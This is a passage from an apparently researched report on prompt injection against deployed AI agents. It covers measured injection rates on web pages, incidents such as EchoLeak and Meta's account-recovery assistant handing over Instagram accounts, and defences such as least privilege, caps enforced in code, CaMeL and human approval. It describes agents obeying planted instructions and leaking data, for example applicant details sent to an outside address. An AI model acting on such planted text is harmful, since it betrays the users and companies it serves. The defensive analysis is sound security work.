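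Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections by giving 13 models the original pages in four formats and asking for summaries. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when software had reduced the page to plain text and 1.1% when it had kept the page's code, probably because the code shows that the text was hidden from readers. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it. The models had no tools, so the test did not measure whether an injection could make an agent take an action such as sending an email.

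Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. The search could not find text behind a login, in other languages, inside images or on pages that show it only to AI agents. It also looked for known phrases, so it was best at finding crude attacks. The EchoLeak email avoided any mention of AI and read like a message to a colleague, so this kind of search would probably have missed it even on a public page.

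#### Google's 32% increase

The study covers a single month, but Google searched several editions of the same archive for injections and found that malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google used its Gemini model to sort the matches by intent, and people checked the results.

Google doesn't give the number of malicious injections in either month. A 32% rise could mean an increase from 25 to 33, which could easily be chance or the work of one person, or from 2,500 to 3,300, which would be hard to dismiss. The figure is therefore weak evidence of a trend, and it measures attempts without showing whether any succeeded.

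Most of the malicious text described in Google's post seemed to come from individual website authors running experiments or playing pranks. Google found few attempts at data theft and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Its search left out most social media.

A second company, Forcepoint, ran its own search. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint took identical templates on several domains as a sign of organised tooling. That is possible, but people also copy text from one another, and Khodayari and colleagues found heavy reuse of templates without any evidence of coordination.

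### Meta's account recovery assistant

In the clearest case of outsiders harming people through a company's support assistant, attackers took over Instagram accounts. Meta, which owns Instagram, had given an AI assistant the power to help users who were locked out of their accounts. The attackers asked the assistant to use an email address they controlled for someone else's account, then reset the password through a link sent to that address. The attack did not work on accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

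Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 20,225. The true number may be lower. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the company counted every account without two-factor authentication whose password someone had reset through the tool and then probably used to log in, and that some of the people who did this may have been the accounts' real owners.

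The victims included the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member, where the attackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images (Krebs on Security, 2026). According to SecurityWeek, criminals reportedly sold many of the high-profile accounts. Neither the filing nor the letter gives a monetary figure for the harm.

It is doubtful that this was prompt injection. Meta says that the assistant "worked properly" and that separate code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. Meta has a reason to defend its AI product, but its explanation fits a video of the attack that Willison (2026) describes, in which the attacker politely asked for the change and got it. Willison thought this hardly qualified as an injection. If the assistant was following Meta's instructions, a model that resisted every injection would have sent the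 same links.

The case is better evidence for the worst-case rule, because anyone who imagined a hostile stranger using the password reset tool would have asked whose email address it accepts.

None of these cases combines an undisputed prompt injection with a named victim and a known financial loss. Such cases may still exist, since a company that loses a modest amount to an attack has little reason to announce it.

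### Criminal tools for sale

Criminals are at least preparing for such attacks. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they were developing tools to use against AI agents. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the security company Proofpoint has seen sellers advertise tools and services for indirect injection, with subscriptions from around $150 a month.

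At that price, an attacker who steals one valuable mailbox could recover the cost many times over. But an advertisement doesn't show that a product works or that anyone has bought it, and criminals cheat their own customers. Proofpoint also sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if they seem like a serious threat. Even so, it reports that attackers still rely mainly on established methods of deceiving people, because those methods still work.

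### Rare, or just unnoticed?

The lack of confirmed losses may mean that successful attacks are rare, or that deployers contain them before they do much damage. It may also mean that successful attacks happen regularly but nobody notices or reports them.

The web searches support the first interpretation. Most planted text is crude, few models follow it, and hardly any of it is designed to steal anything. Criminals have easier options, such as fooling employees or asking Meta's assistant for an account. Google also points out that until recently a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably, so attackers had less to gain. In all three product cases, the people who found the flaw reported it privately and the vendor fixed it before the details became public.

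This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it comes mostly from places where attackers have least to gain. A thief who wants one company's data will email that company, and nobody outside the company can search its mailboxes. Reporting a flaw privately doesn't rule out earlier attacks either. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak after learning of it, and anyone else who knew of it could have used it during that time.

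Victims would probably miss many attacks. EchoLeak kept the planted email out of Copilot's answer, and SearchLeak used a genuine Microsoft link. The forged messages that Kaya and colleagues sent to website chatbots never appeared in the owners' dashboards. Even Meta took 44 days to discover that people were stealing accounts through its assistant. It found out on 31 May, the same day that, according to Krebs on Security, instructions for the attack began to spread on Telegram. The timing suggests that publicity exposed the attack, though Meta doesn't say how it found out.

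Companies that do notice an attack may not disclose it, and vendors have kept quiet about hijacked coding agents on GitHub. Official records may not identify attacks on AI systems either. The Maine notice lists the type of Meta's breach as "Other", so a researcher searching such notices for these attacks could recognise this one only by the name of the attached letter. A fraudulent refund may never reach a public record, since the company can enter it in its accounts as an ordinary refund.

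Suppose each successful attack independently has a chance $q$ of becoming a publicly confirmed case. The chance that $n$ successful attacks produce no confirmed case is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If half of all successful attacks became public, five attacks would have only a 3% chance of all staying hidden. If only 1% became public, even 300 attacks would have a 5% chance of all staying hidden. Nobody knows the real fraction, $q$, but it must differ greatly between types of loss. People notice when they lose control of their Instagram account or when a large sum leaves the company's bank account. They may never notice that someone has copied their emails, and a rejected job candidate has no way of knowing that a rival's CV contained hidden instructions.

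The record is therefore fairly good evidence that prompt injection has not yet caused many large, conspicuous losses, but poor evidence about quiet data theft, small frauds and distorted decisions. A company whose worst case is a series of unearned refunds can learn something from other companies' experience, provided those companies check their refunds. A company whose worst case is the theft of its customer database can learn much less this way, and would do better to look for signs of an attack in its own logs.

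### How long SQL injection took

Successful attacks may become more common, even if they are rare now. Researchers described SQL injection publicly in 1998, and the resulting breaches peaked around 2010, according to David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre. Prompt injection got its name in 2022, so the same interval would put its peak in about 2034. Deployers are now about four years from the discovery of prompt injection, as website owners were from that of SQL injection in 2002. A website owner who had not yet suffered a breach by then would have been wrong to conclude that the flaw was harmless.

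One precedent can't support a forecast, and SQL injection and prompt injection differ in ways that could move the peak in either direction. Companies are adopting language models quickly, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are more valuable targets and criminals can use AI to make attacks cheaper. This would bring the peak forward. The peak could also be higher, because alarmed deployers would have no complete fix equivalent to parameterised queries to adopt.

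SQL injection was slow to disappear partly because developers had to repair their websites one at a time, whereas Microsoft could close EchoLeak for every Copilot customer at once. A vendor that trains a more resistant model can also protect many deployers within weeks, although those who have locked their model version will have to switch. Vendors can do this only for what they control. The website owners in Kaya and colleagues' study had to rely on small plugin makers, most of whom left a known flaw in place. Companies that build their own agents have to correct the agents' permissions themselves, much as website developers in 2002 had to repair their own sites.

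## Limiting what a successful attack can do

A refund limit written into a support assistant's instructions is a weak safeguard. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that because the model reads the limit in the same prompt as the customer's message, the message can override it, however carefully the shop words it. A limit in the refund software is a deterministic control, so ordinary code enforces it and no wording can change it. David C advises designers to concentrate on such controls instead of only trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

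A check outside the model has to cover every route to the same result. A limit on refunds achieves little if the assistant can also issue store credit. A second model is a weaker check than code because it still reads text that the agent controls. Code, however, enforces the policy the company wrote, which may not be what the company meant. Verifying that a policy captures those intentions is still an open research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). Meta attributes its recovery assistant's failure to the surrounding code, which never checked whose email address it was sending reset links to.

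### Removing tools and data

The easiest way to limit the damage is to give the model only the data and tools its task needs, a rule known as least privilege. An assistant that tells customers when a parcel will arrive needs the order's status, but not their payment details or a tool that runs any database query the model writes. A developer can replace that tool with a fixed query in which the model fills in only the order number.

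*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in live software and writes bug reports for engineers. It has read-only access through an intermediate layer that hides the details of the live system. An attacker who took over this agent could write a misleading bug report, which an engineer would then read.

An agent with only a few tools can still be dangerous. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a file assistant that can only search for files and move them. A planted instruction could make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. The builder therefore has to restrict which folders the tools can reach as well as which tools the agent has.

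### Matching privileges to the author of the text

One rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This is easiest to apply when there is only one author. In a support chat, the website can pass the logged-in customer's identity to the order tool, so that the model never supplies it and can't retrieve anyone else's orders. One company in Pan and colleagues' study similarly gives its agent the same access rights as the employee using it.

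Copying the user's rights is not enough when the model also reads other people's text. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot had an employee's access to company files while it read a stranger's email. If a prompt contains text by authors $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and $R(a_i)$ is the set of things author $a_i$ may do, a strict version of the rule would allow only what all of them may do:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \bigcap_{i=1}^{n} R(a_i)$$

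Once a stranger's email is in the prompt, the assistant can be allowed to take almost no actions. It could summarise the email but could not search the employee's files to answer it, though such searches may be the main reason the company bought the assistant. Designs such as CaMeL try to avoid this conflict by keeping the stranger's text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### Setting limits in code

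Besides restricting which tools an assistant may use, a company can limit in code how much the assistant can do with them. For refunds, the software can cap the amount per order, the number per customer and the total per day, and can send money only to the card that paid. If the daily cap is $2,000, an attacker who controls the assistant completely can take at most that much each day. If the accounts department checks refunds weekly, the company can lose at most about $14,000 before anyone looks.

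Code can also check facts that would otherwise go unverified. If software pays a refund only after the warehouse has scanned the returned item, it stops both prompt injections and invented complaints from triggering a refund. However, an honest customer whose sofa arrived broken also has to wait for the money.

### Blocking the ways out

An assistant without an email tool can still leak data through links and images in its replies, and a list of approved domains did not stop EchoLeak or SearchLeak. A safer design for a support chat displays replies as plain text and lets the model choose links only from a fixed list of complete addresses. An attacker then cannot put stolen text in a link, but any stolen text in the reply itself still reaches whoever is using the chat.

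A browser agent can't work from such a short list, because its job is to visit websites. Parker (2025) describes Google's approach in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. Ordinary code restricts any web address the model generates to known, public ones, which excludes an address with private data added to the end. For each task, the design also keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Information the agent has read can only go to sites on the second list. A separate component that never sees web content decides which sites belong on the lists. Google's first release tracked only the second list, because the company wanted to see how the restrictions affected users' tasks.

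Legitimate messages can carry stolen data too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a planted instruction could make an email assistant hide confidential information in a reply using characters that don't appear on screen. Software can strip those characters, but it can't easily recognise a secret that the model has included in an ordinary sentence.

### Three designs for narrower assistants

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose six design patterns for agents with narrower jobs. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

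They apply two of the patterns to a furniture retailer's chatbot, which answers questions about products and handles returns, cancellations and installation appointments. In the action-selector pattern, developers write a list of permitted requests. The software compares each customer's message with the list, carries out the closest match if it is similar enough, and sends the result straight to the customer. Results never go back to the model, so text planted in a delivery note can't influence what happens next. At worst, a hostile customer can trigger a request that the developers already considered safe. However, the chatbot also rejects honest customers' requests if nobody anticipated them.

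When an answer needs a model to put it into words, the context-minimization pattern lets the model write it without seeing the customer's message. If a customer asks for the price of a sofa and adds an instruction to offer 90% off, the system turns the message into a database query, deletes the message, and gives the model only the query and its result. This works only if the query cannot contain the customer's own words, since those could include the instruction. Deleting the message also removes harmless details, such as that the customer needs the sofa by Friday.

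A third pattern, called map-reduce, suits the CV screener. A separate model call reads each CV and may return only a yes or no, and ordinary code collects the answers. A candidate who hides an instruction in a CV can still turn their own no into a yes, but can't change a rival's result or make the system send an email. Each dishonest candidate can therefore cause at most one wrong interview.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

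CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, aims to protect agents with more varied tasks. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The system works as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The program fetches the last email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
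2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. A second model reads the email. It has no tools and has to return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as derived from an untrusted email. Such labels record where each piece of data came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the company's policy. If the address is already a trusted one, the reminder goes out. If it isn't, the user has to approve it.

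Willison had proposed the split between two models in 2023. The labels and policies close a gap in that design, where an instruction in the email could make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

Under CaMeL, planted text can still falsify a summary, or decide which branch the program takes when the plan contains an "if", but it can't add a step that the planning model never wrote. The protection also assumes that the user is honest, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. That assumption fits an employee's email assistant well. In a public support chat, the attacker may be the person whose request becomes the plan, so the company still has to rely on the customer's own limited privileges and on caps in code.

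#### How many tasks CaMeL loses

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of how much CaMeL reduces task completion. The researchers tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. With CaMeL on every agent, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests used no security policies, so the drop comes from the planning method alone, and a company that adds policies may see a larger one.

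Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a record missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for that. In several tasks, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued without accounting for the difference.

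*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL interfered much more with ordinary work on a different set of tasks. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the researchers' own rival system. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to run the comparison, and the adapted code may perform worse than a version tuned for these tasks.

#### When agents give each other instructions

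CaMeL's guarantee can break when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system to send a coworker named Julie a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The agents that handled the database and the summary treated the planted text as data. But the summary then became part of a message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and sent the applicants' details to an outside email address as well as to Julie.

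The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. It lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average. They tested attacks on a second set of tasks, with 949 attempts for each model and design.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
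| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Few attacks succeeded against the two strongest models even without CaMeL, so the results in this table alone may not justify a 13-point loss of completed tasks. But the attacks came from an existing benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large competition in which people who adapted their attacks succeeded against every leading model. The reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is therefore to protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet, which may succeed more often than those in the benchmark.

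#### Successors and use in products

Other researchers extended CaMeL in 2026. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the whole program before any of it runs. CaMeL's own policies judge one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule about the whole task, such as that the agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. If a program breaks such a rule, the planning model gets an example of the violation and can try again. The check rejects some safe programs because it simplifies loops. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It leaves out the security policies, restricts how the planning model can call the second model, and adds redundant checks inside that second model.

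The closest known design to CaMeL in a widely used product is in Chrome. According to Parker, a separate model checks each action the browser agent proposes and vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. This model, partly inspired by CaMeL, receives a description of the action but no web content. Google Cloud describes the same component in the version for businesses. The design is looser than CaMeL because the model that plans the actions still reads the web pages, so a hijacked planner could propose a harmful action that looks reasonable from its description alone. This looser design also lets the agent change its plan when a page turns out differently than expected.

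Somebody also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through. When a policy is too cautious, the user gets repeated permission requests, and the protection then depends on how carefully they read them.

### Human approval

Requiring approval protects a company only if the person approving would object to the attack. Chrome asks the user before its agent makes a payment or sends a message, which makes sense because the user would be the victim. In a public support chat, an employee has to approve refunds because the customer may be the attacker.

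That employee also needs to see what will really happen. If the agent writes the summary on the approval screen, an attacker who controls the agent also controls the summary. The screen should instead take the amount and recipient from the tool call itself, and the order's history from the database. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a vigilant person can still miss information hidden in invisible characters, and that reviewing an email by voice is much harder than reading it.

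The best evidence about attention comes from software development, where agents constantly ask for permission to run commands and change files. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, and 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, 52.3% check the result once it has finished, 40.2% let it run with little monitoring, and 30.8% review changes step by step. Checking at the end works for code that nobody has released yet, but it is too late for an email the agent has already sent.

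Only 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully. A fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they have become less careful over time. One developer explained that the requests all began to look similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may well be worse. The researchers recruited developers through contacts and online communities. Staff who approve refunds all day may behave differently, though they too would see long runs of nearly identical requests.

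Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure showing that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But if one request in 10,000 is hostile, an employee who approves everything without reading is right 99.99% of the time, and that experience gives them no reason to start reading.

The same study describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority. Letting people write rules in advance blocked even fewer of these actions than asking about each one or having a model review them. Participants mostly set their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide on each action themselves.

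Experienced users also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. They found that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. A refund clerk might similarly take a valid order number as proof that the refund is due.

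A company can make approval more useful by asking for it less often. Suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take over 33 hours, more than four people's full working day. If only the 100 largest need approval, one person can review them in under three and a half hours, while a cap in code limits the loss on the rest. The company won't know whether approval works unless it tests the reviewers, for example by adding fake bad requests to the queue and counting how many they catch.

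Reversible actions need less approval. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests show whether an action is reversible and carry a stronger warning if it isn't. A company can also make more actions reversible, for instance by holding each refund for a day before paying it.

### How companies limit agents in practice

Many deployed agents already work within tight limits. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and concentrated on 86 systems in live use or pilots. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of their 20 case studies, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely.

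The interviewed teams adopted these limits mainly for reliability. They ranked the quality and correctness of the output above security, and said security was a by-product of measures such as read-only access. Restrictions were tightest on customer-facing agents, which often had fixed sequences of actions and mandatory approval at critical points. About half of the systems served only or mainly the company's own employees, partly because mistakes there had less serious consequences.

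A step limit makes an agent more reliable by keeping it from going off course during a long task, but it may do little against an attacker. Ten steps are enough for a theft, since EchoLeak needed only one answer to one question, and an unearned refund takes a single tool call. The worst case depends on what each step can reach, and 69% of agents in the same survey retrieved confidential data.

The survey closed in October 2025, and models have become much better at long tasks since then. Companies may have loosened their limits, but there is no comparable later count of steps to confirm it. In 2026, 40.2% of developers told Salerno and colleagues that they let agents run with little monitoring, so long unsupervised runs are common in programming. These developers were describing their own use of coding agents, so their answers don't show how long a bank or a shop lets its agents run unsupervised.

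### What the strongest limits cost

The strictest designs rule out some of the work that companies buy agents to do. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most defences can't support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. "Deal with this supplier's email" is such a task. A person can approve the steps that the defence would otherwise block, but then the process is no longer fully automatic.

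Red Hat describes a design in which agents without privileges convert outside text into structured data, with no free text, before an agent with privileges acts on it. This greatly reduces successful attacks, but developers have to build it separately for each application, and agents sometimes do worse because the conversion removes context. For example, a complaint that a chair leg snapped and injured a child might reach the second agent as only an order number and the word "damaged". The company would then issue a refund but miss the safety problem.

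Whether such a loss is worth accepting depends on the most damage a successful attack could do. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, CaMeL lowers its completion rate by the 13.4 percentage points that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured, and staff finish each failed task for $5. The company then pays staff to finish 1,340 more tasks, which costs $6,700 a month. That would be too much to protect refunds that the software caps at a total of $5,000 a month, but it may be cheap if the agent can reach every customer's records.

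A company can restrict some tasks more than others. The furniture retailer could use the action-selector pattern for cancellations and a freer model for questions about sofas, as long as the freer model has no access to customer data. Staff could handle the few large refunds. Customers would notice the limits mainly when a request involves more than one part of the system. For example, if someone asks which sofa would match the one they ordered last year, the freer model can't look up that order, so the customer has to describe the sofa.

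## Deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and reviewing the decision

After a company has capped refunds and limited what the model can access, some risk remains, and somebody has to decide whether the deployment is still worth having. Long before language models existed, security managers had procedures for such decisions that covered who may decide, what that person has to read first and how long the decision lasts. These procedures carry over well to language models, except that models and tools now change much faster than the procedures were designed for.

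### Who may accept a risk

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which the US standards agency wrote mainly for federal agencies, has one of the most detailed procedures for accepting risk. Before a system goes live, a senior manager called the authorising official decides whether its risk is acceptable and, if it is, issues an authorisation to operate. The official must consider harm to individuals and other organisations as well as to the agency. Other staff can prepare the papers, but the official can't delegate the decision to accept the risk.

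The papers include a summary of the main risks, a plan describing the safeguards, a report on whether the safeguards work, and a list of known faults with plans for fixing them. If the agency does not plan to fix a fault, the list should include the reason. For systems where a failure could do moderate or serious harm, the assessors should be independent of the people who built the system.

The official can attach conditions to the approval and normally sets an expiry date. The official can also grant a short approval for a live test with few users, extra logging and only the functions that need testing. A template form from the US tax agency, the IRS, sets the expiry at three years, which is a long time for a language model, but lets the official change the date if concern about the system grows.

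ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), an international standard for organisations of any size, defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". Tacit acceptance doesn't meet that definition because it involves no decision. Under the standard, an organisation should also have criteria for the risk it will tolerate, and should add safeguards or narrow the system if the remaining risk doesn't meet them. It is best to write the criteria early, because a team that has spent six months building an assistant will be tempted to find any remaining risk acceptable.

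ISO also notes that residual risk can include unidentified risks. This is especially relevant to prompt injection, because the person who signs off accepts the risk of attacks that nobody has invented yet as well as those the testers tried.

In a shop, the head of customer service may be the right person to accept the risk of refund losses, because the losses and the savings both fall on that department's budget. A leak of every customer's address could harm people far outside the department, so someone who answers for the whole company should decide whether to accept that risk. The security chief can advise on both decisions but is poorly placed to weigh the risks against the savings, since security staff are blamed for an attack but get no credit for the savings.

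Many deployers buy an assistant instead of building one. NIST has a procedure for a similar case, in which a customer organisation relies on a supplier's approval of a shared system. The customer reads the supplier's documents, considers how old they are and whether its own setting differs, and asks for more safeguards or adds its own. It then accepts the risk to its own information and remains responsible for that risk. A retailer could do much the same with a vendor's test results, but those results can't cover the order and refund systems that the retailer connects later.

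### A record for a language model

A record for a language model needs some details that a general security form may not include. The table shows what a fictional shop might write about its refund assistant.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What is running | The model version, instructions and tools as of 1 December |
| Who can supply text | Any customer, the authors of attachments, and couriers through delivery notes |
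| Worst case | £5,000 a day in unearned refunds, and false promises in writing |
| Limits in code | £50 a refund, £5,000 in any 24 hours, and no access to other customers' orders |
| Safeguards that depend on a model | The vendor's training, a filter on messages, and instructions to stay on topic |
| Test results | 3,000 attempts to get an unearned refund, none successful, all in English |
| Faults left open | Customers can invent complaints to get small refunds, and checking every complaint would cost more than it saves |
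| Who else could lose | Honest customers, whose refunds wait if an attacker uses up the daily total |
| Decision | The head of customer service accepts the refund risk until 1 June |
| Conditions | Staff review the logs weekly, and the duty manager can switch refunds off |
| What reopens the decision | A new tool, data source or model, or a relevant attack on another company |

Listing the limits enforced in code separately from the safeguards that depend on a model lets the person signing consider what would happen if all of those safeguards failed at once. If the outcome would be tolerable, the decision doesn't depend much on the test results. Otherwise, the company is relying on the model, and the record should make that clear.

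David C wants risk owners to understand that prompt injection will remain a risk whatever product they buy, and warns against vendors who claim to "stop" it. A record that lists a purchased filter but no limits enforced in code is therefore a bad sign. The record should also state what the testers left out. The invented shop tested only in English, so it knows little about attacks in French.

### How strict the official advice is

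According to David C, a system may be a poor use of a language model if its security can't tolerate the remaining risk. The deployer still has to decide what is tolerable.

On 1 May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain set a firmer limit in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give an agent broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise organisations to state in their policies who owns the risk, widen an agent's access in stages, and consider whether they could drop a repetitive process instead of automating it. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies would put containing the risk and keeping mistakes reversible ahead of efficiency. Britain's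 National Cyber Security Centre, where David C works, is one of the six.

Companies had already gone well beyond this. In 2025, Pan and colleagues recorded the field of work for 69 deployed agents, 44% of which were used in finance and banking. External customers were the main users of 40% of agents, and most agents handled confidential data. One agent in the case studies helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, a task that involves medical records. The survey predates the advice, so these companies weren't ignoring it, but few of them could follow it now without withdrawing something they have deployed.

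There is a good case that the advice is too strict. Paying refunds involves money and customer records, so the advice, read literally, rules out the refund assistant. But if ordinary code limits the assistant to £50 a refund and to the logged-in customer's own orders, the most the shop can lose through it may be less than it already loses to dishonest customers. The agencies don't make clear whether a task has to be low-risk before or after such safeguards. If they mean after, they are saying little more than that organisations should take only acceptable risks.

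The rest of the guidance also fits poorly with the limit. The agencies recommend human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action and temporary credentials for high-impact tasks, but an organisation that used agents only for low-risk work would rarely need either. In one of their scenarios, an agent handles support tickets and retrieves account information, while other agents handle billing and refunds. The agencies present this as a warning about poor design, but they recommend fixing it with better permissions and separation, which suggests they expect such systems to exist.

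In the agencies' defence, they are writing partly for government and critical infrastructure, where a mistake can cut off power or water, and they can't inspect each company's code. A simple limit protects organisations that lack the skill to judge their own safeguards, such as the many small firms that would struggle to check what a plugin can reach. Caution about sensitive data is easier to justify than caution about small payments. Nobody can tell from the public record how often attackers quietly steal data, and a company can't recall a leaked medical record, whereas it can cap refunds and absorb the loss.

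The advice therefore seems too strict for small payments whose limits are enforced in code, but about right for agents that can search sensitive records while reading text from strangers.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A shop's refund assistant handles 200,000 chats a year and saves £1 on each, or £200,000 in total. At first the refund software has no limits, and an unearned refund can be as large as £2,000. Someone finds wording that gets the assistant to issue unearned refunds and shares it, and people use it 500 times before the shop notices. If each refund is for £2,000, the shop loses £1,000,000.

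If $N$ is the number of chats a year, $s$ the saving on each, $m$ the number of times people reuse the attack and $r$ the size of each refund, the shop breaks even when the number of such episodes a year is

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{N s}{m r} = \frac{200{,}000 \times 1}{500 \times 2{,}000} = 0.2$$

That is one episode every five years, or about a 20% chance each year. If the shop thinks the chance is higher, it should expect to lose money on the assistant.

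Now suppose the refund software allows at most £50 a refund and £5,000 in total over any 24 hours. If the shop stops an attack within 24 hours, it loses at most £5,000, and it would take 40 such attacks a year to cancel the saving. If the limit reset at midnight instead, an attacker who started in the evening could use two days' allowances.

The total loss still depends on how soon someone notices. The limits allow 100 refunds a day of £50 each, so 500 refunds would take five days and cost £25,000. If nobody noticed for 40 days, the loss would reach £200,000 and cancel the whole year's saving.

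The shop can look up its number of chats and its largest order. It can measure the saving in a pilot, although most service departments still can't show a return on their AI spending. The 500 uses are a guess, and so is the chance of an episode, because published attack success rates don't measure how often anyone will attack this shop. The table shows how much the guesses matter.

| Assumptions | Loss per episode | Yearly saving | Episodes that cancel the saving |
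|---|---|---|---|
| No limits, 500 uses | £1,000,000 | £200,000 | One every 5 years |
| No limits, 50 uses | £100,000 | £200,000 | Two a year |
| No limits, 5,000 uses | £10,000,000 | £200,000 | One every 50 years |
| No limits, 500 uses, saving of 20p a chat | £1,000,000 | £40,000 | One every 25 years |
| Both limits, stopped after five days | £25,000 | £200,000 | Eight a year |
| Both limits, stopped within a day | £5,000 | £200,000 | 40 a year |

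Without limits, the decision depends on the number of uses, which nobody knows, and the break-even rate changes a hundredfold between 50 and 5,000 uses. If the shop sets limits, it can be badly wrong about attackers and still benefit overall, provided it notices within a few days.

A company also needs a criterion for the largest loss it can bear, even if it expects to gain on average. If the yearly chance of an episode were 10%, the assistant without limits would gain the shop an average of £100,000 a year, but a small shop might not survive losing £1,000,000 in one year.

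The sum leaves out data leaks, legal costs and harm to customers, and a refund cap does little to reduce any of them. Suppose the assistant could also search every customer's records, and a leak would cost the shop another £1,000,000 in legal fees and lost business. One leak every five years would then cancel the saving, however tight the refund limits were. Customers would bear further losses that don't appear in the shop's accounts. Restricting the assistant's access to records would be the next step.

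The sum also does not account for losses the shop would have without the assistant. Employees pay some unearned refunds too, so the shop should count only the losses that the assistant adds. It could estimate existing refund fraud from its own accounts, which is probably easier than estimating anything about attackers.

### What organisations have put on record

Few organisations publish their decisions to accept a risk, so there is little evidence of how they do it in practice. The most detailed account concerns the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public health service. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), an audit by the department's inspector general, examines two general-purpose chat tools that staff may use with patient information. The auditors were concerned about risks to patient safety, such as false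 statements in clinical notes, and didn't investigate prompt injection.

#### A risk that nobody formally accepted

US government rules require extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before launch, continued monitoring and human oversight. VA applied them to a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, but not to the chat tools, which it didn't classify as high-impact although staff were using them for similar work. Of the 135 prompts staff had shared through an internal application, the auditors judged 79 to be clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes.

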